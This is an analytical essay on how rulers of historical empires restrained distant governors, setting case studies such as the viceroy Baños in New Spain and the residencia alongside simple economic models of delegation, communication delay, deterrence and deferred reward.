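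The viceroy of Peru, José Fernando de Abascal, used his independence to defend the monarchy. In 1810, without waiting for approval from Spain, he took over Upper Peru (now Bolivia), which belonged to another viceroyalty. He sent troops against the rebels there and in Quito and Chile. He had revenue and soldiers, messages to and from Spain took a very long time, and his king was in captivity, yet he did not rebel. This may be because many wealthy Peruvians remembered a large native uprising in the 1780s and preferred Spain's protection.

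In Mexico a royalist officer, Agustín de Iturbide, led the decisive break with Spain. A military revolt in Spain in 1820 had forced Ferdinand to restore a liberal constitution, which alarmed many Mexican clergymen and officers. The viceroy, Juan Ruiz de Apodaca, sent Iturbide to command the royal army in the south and defeat the rebel leader Vicente Guerrero. In early 1821 Iturbide instead allied with Guerrero, seized a convoy of silver and announced a plan for independence. Many royalist units joined him. In July the troops in Mexico City still loyal to Spain deposed Apodaca because they thought he was not fighting hard enough. Mexico was independent by the end of September.

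### Comparing the cases

The lags in this table are estimates from single journeys or known distances, and the description of each crisis is a judgement.

| Governor or commander | Lag (round trip) | Army | Revenue | Crisis at the centre | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vitellius, AD 69 | about 3 weeks | 7 legions on the Rhine | Gifts from towns and soldiers | Old emperor with no heir | Seized the centre |
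| Vespasian, AD 69 | about 8 weeks | 9 legions, with his allies | Eastern mints, Egypt, allied kings | Civil war | Seized the centre |
| Governors from Greece to the Black Sea, AD 69 | 8 weeks or less | No legions | Provincial taxes | Civil war | Followed Vespasian |
| An Lushan, 755 | about 2 weeks | about 164,000 men | Regional taxes and supplies | Old emperor, hostile chief minister | Claimed the throne, but his revolt failed |
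| Muhammad Ali, 1831 | 2 weeks or more | about 57,000 men at first | State control of land and crops | Sultan's army new and recently beaten | Ruled alone under the sultan |
| Viceroys of Mexico before 1808 | about 5 to 9 months | Few regulars until the 1760s | Silver and taxes | Disputed throne, 1700–14 | No secession |
| Viceroys of Peru before 1808 | about 13 months | Few regulars until the 1760s | Silver and taxes | Disputed throne, 1700–14 | No secession |
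| Iturrigaray, 1808 | about 5 months, but no king to answer | Militia outside the capital | Silver and taxes | King a prisoner | Deposed by local opponents |
| Abascal, 1808–14 | about a year | Royal troops and militia | Silver and taxes | King a prisoner | Stayed loyal |
| Iturbide, 1821 | about 5 months | Royal army of the south, then rebels too | Captured silver | Military revolt in Spain | Broke away |

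Every commander in the table who fought the centre had a large army and faced a ruler who was weak in some way. Vitellius, An Lushan and Muhammad Ali could all have had an answer from the centre within a few weeks. The viceroys, who waited longest for answers, did not rebel the most. This fits the hypothesis that an army and a weak centre predict rebellion better than delay does.

The table cannot prove this, however, because it includes these governors largely because they are famous for having rebelled or, in the viceroys' case, for having stayed loyal. Even if every rebel had commanded an army, most governors with armies might have been loyal, and a great many Roman governors commanded legions without marching on Rome. To know how likely a governor with an army was to rebel, one would need to count the loyal ones too.

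"A weak centre" is also vague. For Galba it meant old age and the lack of an heir, for Xuanzong a feud at court, and for Mahmud an inexperienced army. Almost any government has some weakness that a historian can find after a revolt. The hypothesis would be more convincing if someone had rated each ruler's strength without knowing whether a governor later rebelled.

Comparisons within one crisis are better evidence because they hold more things constant. In AD 69, governors without legions followed Vespasian although they were no closer to Rome than some men who claimed the throne, which supports the part of the hypothesis about armies. Verginius and Abascal count against a strong version of the hypothesis, because each had troops and faced a weak central government but stayed loyal. Mexico's history before independence helps test the part about delay. The mail was no slower in 1821 than in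 1700, but in 1821 a man with an army was ready to break with Spain.

### What larger counts measure

Counts of Roman and Chinese emperors are less affected by the problem of hand-picked cases. Zheng finds that 61.7% of Roman emperors between 27 BC and AD 476 owed their throne to the military, against 20% of Chinese emperors between 221 BC and 1912. The Chinese figure rises to 32% for the Sui and Tang dynasties, when provincial commanders gained civil authority. The Roman figure is 50% for the later empire, after Diocletian and Constantine had tried to balance the army with a bureaucracy and kept the best troops near the emperor. Messages went by horse and ship throughout, so changes in the speed of mail probably don't explain these shifts.

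Zheng attributes the difference between the empires to their neighbours. Rome's enemies were richer relative to Rome, so it gained more from a powerful army and could pay for loyalty partly with plunder. The percentages are consistent with this, but they measure how emperors came to power, so they omit governors' failed revolts and include men whom soldiers in the capital put on the throne, as the guards did with Otho.

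*Shocks to military support and subsequent assassinations in Ancient Rome* (Christian and Elbourne, 2018) finds that low rainfall along the north-eastern frontier predicts more assassinations of Roman emperors. Christian and Elbourne suggest that drought left soldiers hungry, which led to mutiny and weakened the emperor's support. A dry year probably did little to slow the mail, so if they are right, the condition of the troops could endanger an emperor even when communication delay stayed the same. But the study counts murders of emperors, which often happened far from any rebellious province.

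*Power laws in the Roman Empire* (2020) examines how long emperors reigned before a violent death. Whether an emperor came from Italy or a province made no clear difference, but those who inherited the throne tended to last longer and were more likely to die naturally. This fits the idea that an undisputed succession protected the centre. However, the cause may run the other way, because emperors could pass on the throne more easily in peaceful times.

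None of these studies compares governors by their distance from the capital. A direct test would need a list of every governor in each year, including the loyal ones, with his troops, his revenue, the time a letter took to arrive and the state of the succession. Researchers could then compare governors who had equal armies but different delays. That comparison would still miss part of the effect of delay if rulers gave the largest armies to the governors who were hardest to direct. Researchers would also have to examine who received an army, and whether the ruler would have kept those troops under his own command if letters had travelled faster.

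## How did rulers restrain governors they could not direct?

A ruler who could not direct a distant governor could still choose him carefully, limit his means, have others watch him and judge him afterwards. Slow mail did not spoil these restraints. A ruler chose an army's commander, for example, long before the commander needed orders. In the condition for a dishonest official, *kG* > *pF*, limiting his means lowers *G*, what he can make. Watching him raises *p*, the chance of punishment, and a trial at the end of his term can impose *F*, what he loses. Choosing well can make the condition irrelevant, because an honest governor will not steal even when he would profit from it.

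### Choosing the governor

Xu (2017), in *The Costs of Patronage*, quotes a summary of how the British Colonial Office controlled distant colonies: "Their original act is sending a good governor, and their check is dismissing him". Until 1930, the Secretary of State for the Colonies appointed governors at his own discretion and could choose his friends. In theory, a minister may know a friend's abilities better than a stranger's, and the friend may be more loyal, but the friend may also expect the minister to forgive poor work.

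To find out which effect was stronger, Xu collected records on 456 governors of 70 colonies between 1854 and 1966. He counted a governor as connected to the minister if they shared ancestors, were both aristocrats or had attended the same elite school or university. Ministers lasted about three years on average, while a governor's posting was for six, so a governor could gain or lose a connection only because the minister in London had changed. Xu compared the years of each governor's career when he was connected with the years when he was not.

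Before 1930, the same governor earned 10% more when he was connected. Each post had a fixed salary, so the increase came from moves to better-paid colonies, which also tended to be larger and closer to London. In the same post, he raised 4% less revenue a year when connected. He also granted more exemptions from customs duties and invested less. Connected governors faced more reports of social unrest and received fewer honours. Without these signs, low revenue would be weak evidence of bad government, since the people who paid less tax may have been pleased.

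In 1930 a reform put appointments under an independent board, and both the pay gap and the revenue gap disappeared. The Depression began at about the same time, but it should have hurt connected and unconnected governors alike, so the reform is the better explanation. Xu compares each man with himself and finds that the same man did worse when a friend was in charge of his career, so the revenue gap cannot arise simply because aristocrats made worse governors.

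### Limiting his time and his means

In the seventeenth century a Spanish viceroy's legal term was three years. A fixed term let the crown remove him by naming a successor, without having to prove wrongdoing. It also gave him less time to build a following. An Lushan's emperor, by contrast, left him in command for years and kept enlarging his army.

The crown used this device against Juan de Leyva, count of Baños and viceroy of New Spain, who got round it for a time. According to the historian Pierre Ragon's *¿Abusivo o corrupto?* (2016), Baños took office on 16 September 1660, and in 1662 the Council of the Indies secretly decided to replace him. In April 1663 it wrote to Diego Osorio de Escobar, the bishop of Puebla, telling him to take over as soon as the viceroy's three years ended that September. Baños hid the order and governed until 29 June 1664. Short accounts say the crown dismissed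 him that year. Ragon's earlier article, *Servir a la Corona* (2010), dates the handover to 28 June, but also calls the day a Sunday and the feast of St Peter, which both fell on the 29th.

So the crown did not cut his term short, and he outstayed it by more than nine months. Since March, people in Mexico City had suspected him of concealing the order. A witness later recalled asking Juan de Oceta, who sold mercury to the miners for Baños, about the missing mail, and Oceta joking that eight or ten more months in government was a great thing. Bishop Osorio y Escobar's 1664 letter to the Council, *Carta del Obispo don Diego Osorio y Escobar al Consejo de Indias*, is about the search for the packets that held his commission. Even when a term expired on a known date, the lawful successor still had to prove his right to the office, and the proof had to come from Spain.

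Short terms also gave a dishonest governor a reason to hurry. Suppose that he can strip a province bare for 100,000 pesos, after which it yields nothing, or take 40,000 a year and leave people enough to go on working. If he has two years, stripping it pays better, since he could otherwise make only 80,000. With three years or more, he does better by holding back. Estimates of what some viceroys made privately, most of which Ragon takes from other historians, fit this reasoning:

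| Viceroy | Time in office | Private gain (pesos) | Per year (pesos) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Castelldosrius, Peru, 1707–10 | 3 years | 1,294,060 | about 430,000 |
| Baños, New Spain, 1660–64 | 3 years 9 months | probably over 1 million | over 260,000 |
| Castelfuerte, Peru, 1723–36 | 12 years | 789,778 | about 66,000 |
| Amat, Peru, later 18th century | 15 years | 1,832,250 | about 122,000 |

The two men with short terms made far more per year, but four cases are too few to prove much. Castelldosrius governed when French smuggling with Peru was booming, and he took up to a quarter of the value of the smugglers' deals to leave them alone. He also died in office, so he may have expected to stay longer. The figure for Baños is the least certain because it rests on the claims of his victims and enemies. They said, for example, that his family put 450,000 pesos into the Manila trade over three years.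 A successful voyage doubled the money, so this trade alone could have made a profit of 450,000 pesos. The last of these ships returned to Mexico in January 1665, after he had lost his office, and he stayed until the spring of 1666, perhaps partly to sell the cargo.

The crown tried to limit a viceroy's means as well as his time in office. It had rules against bringing a large family, but Baños broke them by pressing the king to let many of his relatives come. His retainers and his eldest son, Pedro de Leyva, then held fifteen governorships in Oaxaca, a region rich in cotton and the red dye cochineal. New Spain also had few regular soldiers, but the crown could keep a viceroy weak only while his territory was safe. The English had taken Jamaica in 1655 and were raiding the Caribbean, and in May 1662 Baños increased the capital's militia companies from ten to eighteen and created twelve more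 in other towns. His sons took commands in the militia, and the family used it to frighten its opponents.

### Watching him through others

The judges of the audiencia, the high court, also watched the viceroy and usually stayed in their posts much longer than he did. The Council of the Indies could compare the judges' letters with those of bishops and treasury officials.

Having several correspondents gave the crown much less protection when they all sent their letters through the same port. Suppose that five officials write to Madrid. If a viceroy must stop each letter separately and has an even chance each time, he has about a 3% chance of stopping all five. His chances are much better if he can intercept the letters together. Nearly all the mail between Mexico and Spain passed through Veracruz, and colonists complained throughout Baños's term that he was holding it back. Near the end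 of that term, Pedro de Leyva moved to Veracruz and seized the mail chests from arriving ships before they had anchored. Gregorio de Guijo, a diarist of the time, wrote that viceroys had interfered with the mail for more than twenty years.

Baños could also remove the people who wrote. Under him Gaspar de Castro, a judge of the audiencia, and several treasury officials went into exile outside the capital, and they got their posts back after his fall. Other judges worked with him. After native people in Tehuantepec rose against their governor in 1660, the judge Juan Francisco Montemayor de Cuenca toured the region to restore order. Bishop Osorio accused him of using the tour to set up new forced sales for the viceroy's men. Osorio also claimed that Montemayor had disappeared for three months, supposedly ill, to work a silver mine, and had brought native children back as slaves.

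Despite these obstacles, the Council learned of the abuses early, but it had more trouble stopping them. Francisco Diez Aux de Armendáriz, a district governor, wrote to it on 28 February 1661, five months after Baños arrived. He had held his post for only two months when the viceroy named a successor, who had probably offered more money for it. The Council did not discuss his letter until July 1662. Ragon suspects that the viceroy's few friends in Madrid delayed such complaints, though the letter may also have waited for a ship. By then the Council had already heard about the family's conduct from others, and in May 1662 it had ordered Pedro de Leyva home. He was still in Mexico two years later.

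As the viceroy's rival, Bishop Osorio had a reason to look for faults, which can make him a good source, but he may have exaggerated them for the same reason. He waited until December 1662 to send the Council his long denunciation. By then, Ragon thinks, people in Mexico probably knew that Madrid meant to end the viceroy's government. Four months later the Council chose Osorio to succeed him.

Rival officials could also bring the government to a halt. In April 1664 Osorio fled to a convent outside the capital to escape the viceroy's men, and Baños then tried to send him into exile. For almost three months New Spain had a viceroy whose term had expired and a successor who could not take office. When Osorio took over, crowds threw stones at Baños, who shut himself in the palace. Osorio then cancelled about three quarters of Baños's appointments. Peru's audiencia had gone further in 1544, when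 it deposed Núñez Vela and opened the way for Gonzalo Pizarro to take power.

When ordinary reports were not enough, the king could order a *visita*, an inspection of officials still in office, such as Tello's inspection of Mendoza in the 1540s. The inspector, or *visitador*, could question witnesses, examine accounts and bring charges, and nobody knew in advance when he would come. An inspector sent from Spain had no local business partners to protect, but he had to make a long voyage and knew little about the place when he arrived. A local judge such as Montemayor could start sooner but might be the viceroy's friend.

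Juan de Palafox, bishop of Puebla and the crown's visitador (inspector) in New Spain in the 1640s, calculated that the viceroy Salvatierra had made 600,000 pesos in three years by selling temporary appointments in most of the 150 districts he governed. Ragon finds the calculation plausible. Salazar Andreu (2022) writes in *El obispo virrey Diego Osorio Escobar y Llamas* that Palafox went unrewarded for denouncing such abuses. His example could have discouraged later inspectors. An inspection also interfered with the government it was meant to improve, because officials who expected charges had reason to stop cooperating with the inspector and with each other.

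### Judging him afterwards

Every Spanish official, including a viceroy, faced a *residencia*, a judicial review of his conduct, at the end of his term. The name comes from his duty to reside where he had served until the review was over, though a viceroy could often leave a representative instead. A judge opened the case publicly there. He questioned witnesses in secret, using a fixed list of questions, and accepted lawsuits from anyone the official had harmed. He then drew up charges, heard the defence and gave a sentence, which the official could appeal to the Council.

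The procedure suited an empire where messages travelled slowly. The judge worked near the witnesses, and the official had lost the power to punish them. The crown did not have to decide anything while he was still governing. Victims of Baños who had kept quiet for years sued for their money or their posts once he was out of office, and the judge brought 178 charges against him. His predecessor, the duke of Alburquerque, had faced 31, and his two successors faced 12 each.

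These totals are a poor measure of guilt. The judge reviewing Alburquerque, Juan Ginés Morote, had questioned 113 witnesses and charged 24 people over a scheme to divert untaxed silver. Ragon has no doubt that Alburquerque was its main beneficiary. But the crown had itself weakened the review by appointing Alburquerque's cousin, Baños, as the next viceroy. Alburquerque, who was the head of Baños's family, had asked him for protection, and Baños imprisoned Morote.

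Some of the 178 charges also concerned things the king wanted done. Seven arose from the new militia, whose captains had to pay for much of their men's equipment and food. Baños exploited this by letting men off for 500 to 1,000 pesos each, but the English threat was real, and any viceroy who raised troops would have made enemies. In three years he also sent the Philippines more than 1.4 million pesos and 1,200 soldiers, which the colony badly needed. A governor who expects the local people to judge him has reason to treat them well, but also to neglect any royal order they dislike.

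Baños fought the residencia by challenging judges, which the law allowed. He objected to eleven in a year. The Council complained in July 1663 that he was only trying to delay the case, but the third judge it named, Cristóbal de Calancha, had to withdraw a few months after opening the case because Baños had challenged him too. Many of the most prominent colonists never testified. Ragon thinks they had too much to lose, since they also profited from royal office, and feared that ordinary people would become bolder if the elite quarrelled in public.

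Baños faced much more trouble than other viceroys who got rich. Ragon says this may be partly because he was greedier than most, but puts more weight on his lack of friends. The Council's president had left to become viceroy of Naples, and the lawyer who replaced him had little interest in defending an aristocrat. The colonists noticed, and complained more freely. If this is right, *p* depended on politics in Madrid at least as much as on what a viceroy had done, and a future viceroy could protect himself by making friends at court instead of governing honestly.

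A rich viceroy could also pay to settle his case. The count of Monclova, who governed Peru from 1689 to 1705, settled with the crown for a million pesos. A later duke of Alburquerque, viceroy of New Spain from 1702, settled for 700,000. Ragon assumes that each man had made more than he paid. If so, the crown was in effect taking a share of the theft, and *kG* was larger than *F*. Under the formula, the threat would then have failed even if punishment had been certain (*p* = 1).

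For lower officials, the post of reviewing judge was for sale. A town councillor testified that under Baños a man paid 400 or 600 pesos to judge a district governor's residencia. The buyer presumably expected to get his money back from the governor he was judging. Another witness had seen commissions with the judge's name left blank, which people pawned in shops. Yet the crown depended on the viceroy to review other officials. The Bancroft Library's *Documents for the history of Mexico, circa 1524-1855* lists a royal order of 8 July 1661 for Baños to hold the residencia of two former governors of Campeche.

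The residencia may still have been useful. Baños fought it hard, probably because he feared it. It may also have restrained more cautious men, but this is difficult to see in the records because judges had less to record when officials stole less. Baños's successors faced few charges, which could reflect better conduct, more friends or a wish for quiet after the scandal.

### Letting the colonists restrain him

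Spain relied mainly on officials to check other officials. Britain's American colonies also had elected assemblies, which voted taxes and in several colonies paid the governor's salary. The political scientist Sean Gailmard (2017) argues in *Building a New Imperial State* that such assemblies could also serve the crown's interests by restraining its governors, although historians often treat them as limits on the crown.

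In Gailmard's model, settlers decide whether to invest under a governor who wants to take more from them than is good for the crown. If they expect him to take too much, they won't invest, and the crown has little to tax. An assembly that can limit the governor makes investment safer.

A simplified example with invented numbers shows when an assembly matters to the crown. Planting a crop costs a settler £100. The crown takes 10% of the harvest and an unchecked governor takes another 40%, so the settler will plant only if the harvest is worth at least £200. If an assembly holds the governor to 10%, the settler keeps 80% and will plant for a harvest of £125 or more. For a harvest worth £150, the crown therefore gets £15 with an assembly and nothing without one. The assembly doesn't affect whether he plants if the harvest is worth £300, when he always does, or £110, when he never does. This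 is consistent with Gailmard's finding that the crown needs the assembly when returns on investment are moderately high.

He reports that the history of the American colonies is consistent with the model. This shows that the crown could have gained from assemblies, not that it created them for this purpose. Virginia's assembly began in 1619 under a private company, five years before the crown took over the colony. The assemblies did not restrain only the governor. New York's refused the governor's call to meet after George II's death, and in the following years colonial assemblies helped to organise resistance to British taxes.

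Hill, in *The Agency Problem of Empire*, a conference paper of 2010 that he marked as work in progress, looks for a similar restraint in the later British Empire. He compares it with high pay. An employer can pay an agent more than he could earn elsewhere, so that dismissal hurts, which economists call an *efficiency wage*. Leaving out interest, what a governor would lose is

*F* = *B*(*n* − *x*)

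where *B* is the yearly pay above his next best job, *n* is the number of years he could expect to serve if he behaved, and *x* is the number of years between an offence and his dismissal. Suppose that *B* is £1,000, *n* is ten and *x* is one. He would lose £9,000. If a telegraph line cut *x* almost to zero, London could reduce *B* to £900 and make the same threat. A government that used pay in this way should therefore have lowered salaries when the telegraph arrived.

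Hill tested this with 2,581 salary records from the Colonial Office's annual lists, starting in 1864. He compared salaries in the same colony before and after the telegraph arrived, arguing that the timing depended on the colony's position along the cable route rather than on its governor's behaviour. Salaries fell by about £34 on average, with a standard error of £30, so the true change may well have been zero. A cut of £100, as in the example, lies just outside the 95% confidence interval. Governors in colonies where more settlers died were also paid less, although their shorter expected careers should have required a larger *B*. Hill concludes that London did not use pay to control its governors.

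Hill's test may have missed another form of the same incentive. In Xu's data each post had a fixed salary, and a governor earned more by moving to a better-paid colony. London could therefore have rewarded good conduct with promotion without changing any post's salary, which a comparison within colonies would not detect. However, Xu's results suggest that before 1930 ministers gave some of the best posts to their friends.

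Hill calls his alternative ceding *residual claimancy*. A residual claimant keeps whatever gain or loss is left after everyone else has been paid, as the owner of a shop does. Hill argues that the minister in London was the empire's residual claimant because a colonial scandal damaged his prestige. The minister could cede part of the claim by giving settlers control over local policy. They would benefit from a good governor and suffer under a bad one, and they were close enough to see what he did. Hill compares this to a shop that promises a free purchase to any customer who does not get a receipt, so that customers check the cashier on the owner's behalf.

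The fullest form was *responsible government*, in which elected colonists controlled domestic policy. Nova Scotia received it in 1848, most of the Australian colonies and New Zealand in the 1850s, and the Cape Colony in 1872. Colonies with few settlers, such as the Gold Coast, did not receive it. Hill explains that merchants who wanted a quick profit might have provoked a revolt, whereas settlers who meant to stay had a reason to keep the peace.

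The evidence for this part is historical narrative rather than a statistical test. London had other reasons to give way, and Hill notes that a failed rebellion, such as Canada's in 1837, often led to more self-government. Settlers could also win over the governor. Hill cites governors who supported cheap loans for their colonies, hesitated to demand repayment and argued that the colonists should not have to pay for their own defence.

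The Cape had had responsible government for six years when Frere issued the ultimatum that led to war with the Zulus, but the colonists had no formal power to stop him because foreign policy was outside their control. Hill thinks it quite possible that some colonists pressed Frere to fight because they hoped for cheap land. The Zulus, who had the strongest interest in restraining him, had no say in his government.

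## When does delay make it better to let the governor decide?

Every restraint on a distant governor still left him some freedom, and a ruler had to decide how much to give him. The governor knew the current state of the province, while an order from the capital rested on a report he had written months earlier. But he also wanted things that the ruler did not. A small model with invented numbers can illustrate how delay changes the balance between the problem of outdated orders and the problem of conflicting aims, though it does not describe any real empire.

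### A threshold for delegation

Suppose a ruler has to set the size of a frontier garrison, and the right size changes as threats come and go. Measured in hundreds of men, the right size drifts at random with a variance of *s* per month. If *s* is 1, it typically moves by about 100 men in a month. Random moves partly cancel out, so it moves by about 200 men in four months and 400 in sixteen.

The governor reports the right garrison size, and the ruler's order arrives *L* months later. The ruler's best order is the number in the report, because the need is as likely to have risen since the report as to have fallen. When the order arrives, its expected squared error is *sL*. Squaring the error treats one large mistake as worse than several small ones, which makes sense for a garrison that could lose its fort if it is 400 men short.

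The governor can see the right size for himself, but he always wants *b* more than that, perhaps because a larger command brings him prestige. If he decides, the squared error is always *b*². The ruler should therefore let him decide if

*b*² < *sL*

With *s* = 1 and a governor who wants 200 men too many (*b* = 2), the threshold is a round trip of four months. If the round trip takes sixteen months, the ruler should let the governor decide as long as the governor wants fewer than 400 men too many.

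This is the ratio *R* = *L*/*T* again, with *T* = *b*²/*s*, the time the right size takes to drift by as much as the governor's and ruler's wishes already differ. With these values of *s* and *b*, and best-case mail times between Calcutta and London, London should have let a governor decide in 1820 but sent the same governor orders in 1860.

Infrequent ships make orders even more outdated, because each order stays in force until the next one arrives. With one ship a year, as at Manila, the information behind the current order is on average six months older than *L*.

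The threshold also depends on how conditions change. A garrison's needs may return to normal after each crisis instead of drifting without limit. If a tenth of any departure from normal fades each month, the ruler's expected squared error never exceeds about 5.3, however slow the mail is. The governor with *b* = 2 should then be allowed to decide only when the round trip is longer than about seven months. A governor who wants more than about 230 men too many should never be allowed to decide, whatever the delay.

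A ruler who doesn't know a governor's *b* should be more cautious about delegating than the average *b* would suggest. Suppose half the candidates want 100 men too many and half want 500 too many. Their squared errors average 13, so orders are better than a free hand when the round trip takes twelve months. Squaring their average *b* of 3 gives only 9, which would wrongly favor a free hand. If the ruler could identify the candidates who want only 100 too many, he could safely delegate to one of them even with a round trip of two months.

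The ruler can also let the governor decide up to a ceiling. With a round trip of four months, a fixed order and full delegation each give a loss of 4. If the drift follows a normal distribution, the best ceiling is about 100 men above the last reported number, and it reduces the loss to about 2.6. With a round trip of sixteen months, the best ceiling is about 650 men above that number, and it reduces the loss only from 4 to 3.9. Such limits therefore help most when orders and delegation perform about equally well. They also require a governor who respects them, and Kaufman did not do so in the Ili valley.

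### When the ruler cannot trust the report

So far the governor has reported honestly, but he has a reason to exaggerate if he knows that the ruler will act on his report. Dessein (2002), in *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, compares handing a decision to a better-informed agent with asking for the agent's advice and then deciding oneself. He finds that the principal should hand over the decision as long as their conflict of interest is not too large relative to the principal's uncertainty. In the garrison model, *b* measures the conflict, and *sL* measures the uncertainty, which delay increases.

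Even without delay, a governor's advice can be of little use to a ruler who wants something different. Suppose the right garrison is anywhere from 0 to 1,000 men, with every size equally likely, and the governor always wants 100 more than that. If the ruler believed the governor's exact figures, the governor would add 100 to each. The ruler would learn to subtract 100, and the governor would then add more.

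Only a vague report can be honest in these circumstances. The governor might report "small" for a need below 300 men and "large" for anything above it. The ruler would then do best to send 150 men for a small need and 650 for a large one. If the true need is exactly 300, the governor wants 400, which is halfway between the two, so he does not care which word he uses. He prefers the smaller force when the need is below 300 and the larger one when it is above, so he has no reason to lie. But the ruler's typical error is about 176 men, compared with 100 if he lets the governor decide.

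With no report, the ruler's typical error would be about 289 men, so in this example he should delegate unless the number of men the governor wants is too high by more than that. The first model's four-month threshold is too high for a ruler who cannot trust his reports, because his orders will be worse than *sL* implies.

Delegation is no longer the better choice when the conflict of objectives is large enough. In a later discussion of Dessein's result, Foerster and Habermacher write that a decision-maker whose objectives differ considerably from the specialist's may keep authority and tolerate noisy communication to avoid losing control.

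Dessein finds that keeping a veto typically leaves the principal worse off than delegating fully, unless the conflict of interest is extreme. Distance also delayed the veto, and a governor's act usually stood until it arrived, as Sande's seizure of the treasury officials' grants did.

Dessein also finds that the principal sometimes does best by giving the decision to an intermediary. In *Transfer of Authority within Bureaucracy*, a minister instead keeps the decision but hears from a junior official through a senior one, who has the opposite bias and filters the junior's reports. This works better than delegation for some range of disagreement. The Dutch Company's headquarters at Batavia was an intermediary, but its officials had private interests that did not offset those of the traders.

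### Punishing him later

A governor with a free hand can also steal. The earlier condition for a dishonest official, *kG* > *pF*, had no term for the wait before punishment. Suppose that he gains *G* now and, with probability *p*, suffers a penalty *P* after *T* months. He cares less about a penalty the further away it is, so each month of waiting multiplies its weight by *d*, a number below 1. The penalty deters him if

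*P* ≥ *G* / (*p* × *d*<sup>*T*</sup>)

Let *G* be 10, *p* 0.5 and *d* 0.98. If punishment comes after one month, the penalty has to be at least 20.4. After sixteen months, it has to be at least 27.6, only about a third more. Lowering the chance of punishment from 50% to 37% would raise the minimum penalty by as much as those fifteen extra months.

Delay matters much more if it changes something else as well:

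| Assumption | Penalty needed, *T* = 1 | Penalty needed, *T* = 16 |
|---|---|---|
| One theft, and delay only postpones the penalty | 20.4 | 27.6 |
| He may also die first (*d* = 0.96) | 20.8 | 38.4 |
| He entrenches himself, and *p* falls by 5% each month | 21.5 | 62.8 |
| He steals 10 every month until the penalty | 20.4 | 382 |

The second row adds about a one-in-five chance of dying each year, near the top of the range for the English Company's servants in Asia. The last row has the largest number, but it depends on the governor having something left to steal, and a later court could in principle take the money back.

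Entrenchment is the greater danger because a larger penalty may not prevent it. A governor can use the time to give posts to his relatives, drive out hostile judges and seize the mail, as Baños did in New Spain. If he brings *p* down to zero, no penalty will deter him.

The chance of punishment also depends on whether the ruler wants to punish. The economist Roger Myerson shows in *Local agency costs of political centralization* (2021) that a ruler might prefer to keep an official who diverts money from public services if the official gives the ruler a share. The Spanish crown came close to this when it let rich viceroys pay to settle their cases.

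There is also a limit to the penalty a ruler can credibly threaten. Padró i Miquel and Yared's *The Political Economy of Indirect Control* models a government that relies on a local authority to prevent disturbances such as riots or tax evasion. When a large disturbance occurs, the government cannot tell whether the local authority was negligent or unlucky. It can punish the authority by sending in troops, but this harms both sides.

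The best threat would be an intervention that never ended, but the government can't bind itself in advance to carry it out. Force also hurts the government, so it will intervene only if it expects cooperation to resume afterwards, and the harsher the intervention, the sooner it has to end. Beyond a certain point, more force shortens the punishment so much that it becomes milder overall. This limits how severe a credible punishment can be. If the limit were 40, a ruler could deter the governors in the first two rows of the table after sixteen months, but not those in the last two.

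Padró i Miquel and Yared also find that the best policy includes temporary, repeated interventions. The threat of intervention works only if the government carries it out after some large disturbances, including some that the local authority did its best to prevent. One of their historical cases is early imperial Rome, which used subsidies, favours and the threat of invasion to keep client rulers along its borders obedient.

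### Paying him later

A ruler who cannot impose a large enough penalty may be able to withhold a reward instead. Myerson (2009), in *Fundamental theory of institutions*, starts from a rule that he credits to the economists Gary Becker and George Stigler. An official who would forfeit his future rewards if caught will stay honest only if those rewards are worth at least his gain from abuse divided by the chance of discovery. This rule is the deterrence formula with no wait. If the gain is 10 and the chance of discovery is 0.5, the rewards must be worth at least 20.

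*Moral Hazard in High Office and the Dynamics of Aristocracy* (Myerson 2015) studies governors who might steal in secret or openly rebel. Myerson had set out the formulas for an earlier version of this model in the 2009 lecture. The ruler cannot see whether a governor is honest, only the costly crises in the province, which occur at an average rate of *α* a month under an honest governor and at a higher rate, *β*, under a corrupt one. Corruption brings the governor a hidden income of *γ* a month, and a rebellion would be worth *D* to him. His *credit* is the present value of all the rewards he can still expect.

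A crisis has to reduce the governor's credit, even though he may only have been unlucky. The reduction is

*τ* = *γ* / (*β* − *α*)

A month of corruption gains the governor *γ* and adds *β* − *α* to the expected number of crises. If he loses *τ* with each crisis, he gains nothing on average by being corrupt.

For illustration, suppose *γ* is 1, *α* is 0.02 and *β* is 0.12, which makes *τ* 10. An honest governor then has a crisis about every four years and a corrupt one about every eight months. Suppose also that a rebellion is worth 60 to the governor. He would rebel if his credit fell below 60, so it must be at least 70 before any crisis, and a new governor starts with 70.

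If a crisis strikes at once, the ruler cannot leave the governor with a credit of 60, because the threat of losing another 10 would then drive the governor to rebel. The ruler also cannot make dismissal certain, because the governor learns of the crisis first and would rebel rather than come to court and lose everything. Myerson's solution is a trial with an uncertain outcome. The governor has a six in seven chance of returning to office with a credit of 70, and a one in seven chance of dismissal with nothing. On average this is worth 60, just enough to bring him to court.

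The ruler can make such trials rarer by paying the governor late. The governor can lose money only until he receives it, so owing it to him can keep him honest for years. The ruler should therefore pay nothing in cash until the governor's credit reaches *H*, the largest debt that the governor can trust the ruler to pay. Until then, the credit grows with interest, plus a small allowance for the crises that even an honest governor will have. At an interest rate of 1% a month, it would grow from 70 to an *H* of 120 in about 44 months without a crisis. After that, the ruler would pay the governor 1.4 a month in cash until the next crisis.

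Promotion can work as deferred pay. Myerson (2024), in *Local Politics in Nations and Empires*, points out that a high office costs the state less if it goes to someone whom the state already owes a reward, because the appointment both settles that debt and gives the official a reason to keep serving well. He adds that officials who care about their children will also accept posts for the children as part of their own reward. The promise of reward can then extend beyond the official's own career, but the governing elite tends to become hereditary.

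### Why the ruler's word sets the limit

The ruler has a strong motive to cheat, because dismissing a governor cancels the debt and lets him sell the office again. Governors who expect this will not value his promises highly, so *H* will be low. If *H* were below 70 in the example, he could not keep them both honest and loyal.

The sale of posts in Peru suggests a partial remedy. The crown owed a refund to a buyer it dismissed. This protected guilty men, but it also meant that the crown gained less by making false charges.

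Myerson thinks that the ruler needs witnesses, such as a council of high officials who can see whether he gives each governor a fair trial. If the ruler cheats one governor, the others will stop trusting him and may steal or rebel. *The Autocrat's Credibility Problem and Foundations of the Constitutional State* (Myerson 2008) makes a similar argument about the captains who fight for a ruler against his challengers. If the captains talk to each other at court, a ruler who cheats one of them risks losing the support of them all, not just the one he cheated.

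Whether this threat is strong enough depends on how much the ruler needs the captains. Suppose his lands bring in 100 a year, a challenger arrives on average every four years, and he discounts the future at 5% a year. If he cheats his captains, he keeps all 100 but loses to the next challenger, so his position is worth about 333. If he pays them half his income and wins four battles in five, his position is worth 500, and he will keep his promises. But if he pays them half and wins only half his battles, his position is worth about 286, and he will cheat them. His promises are most believable when loyal captains make him likely to win.

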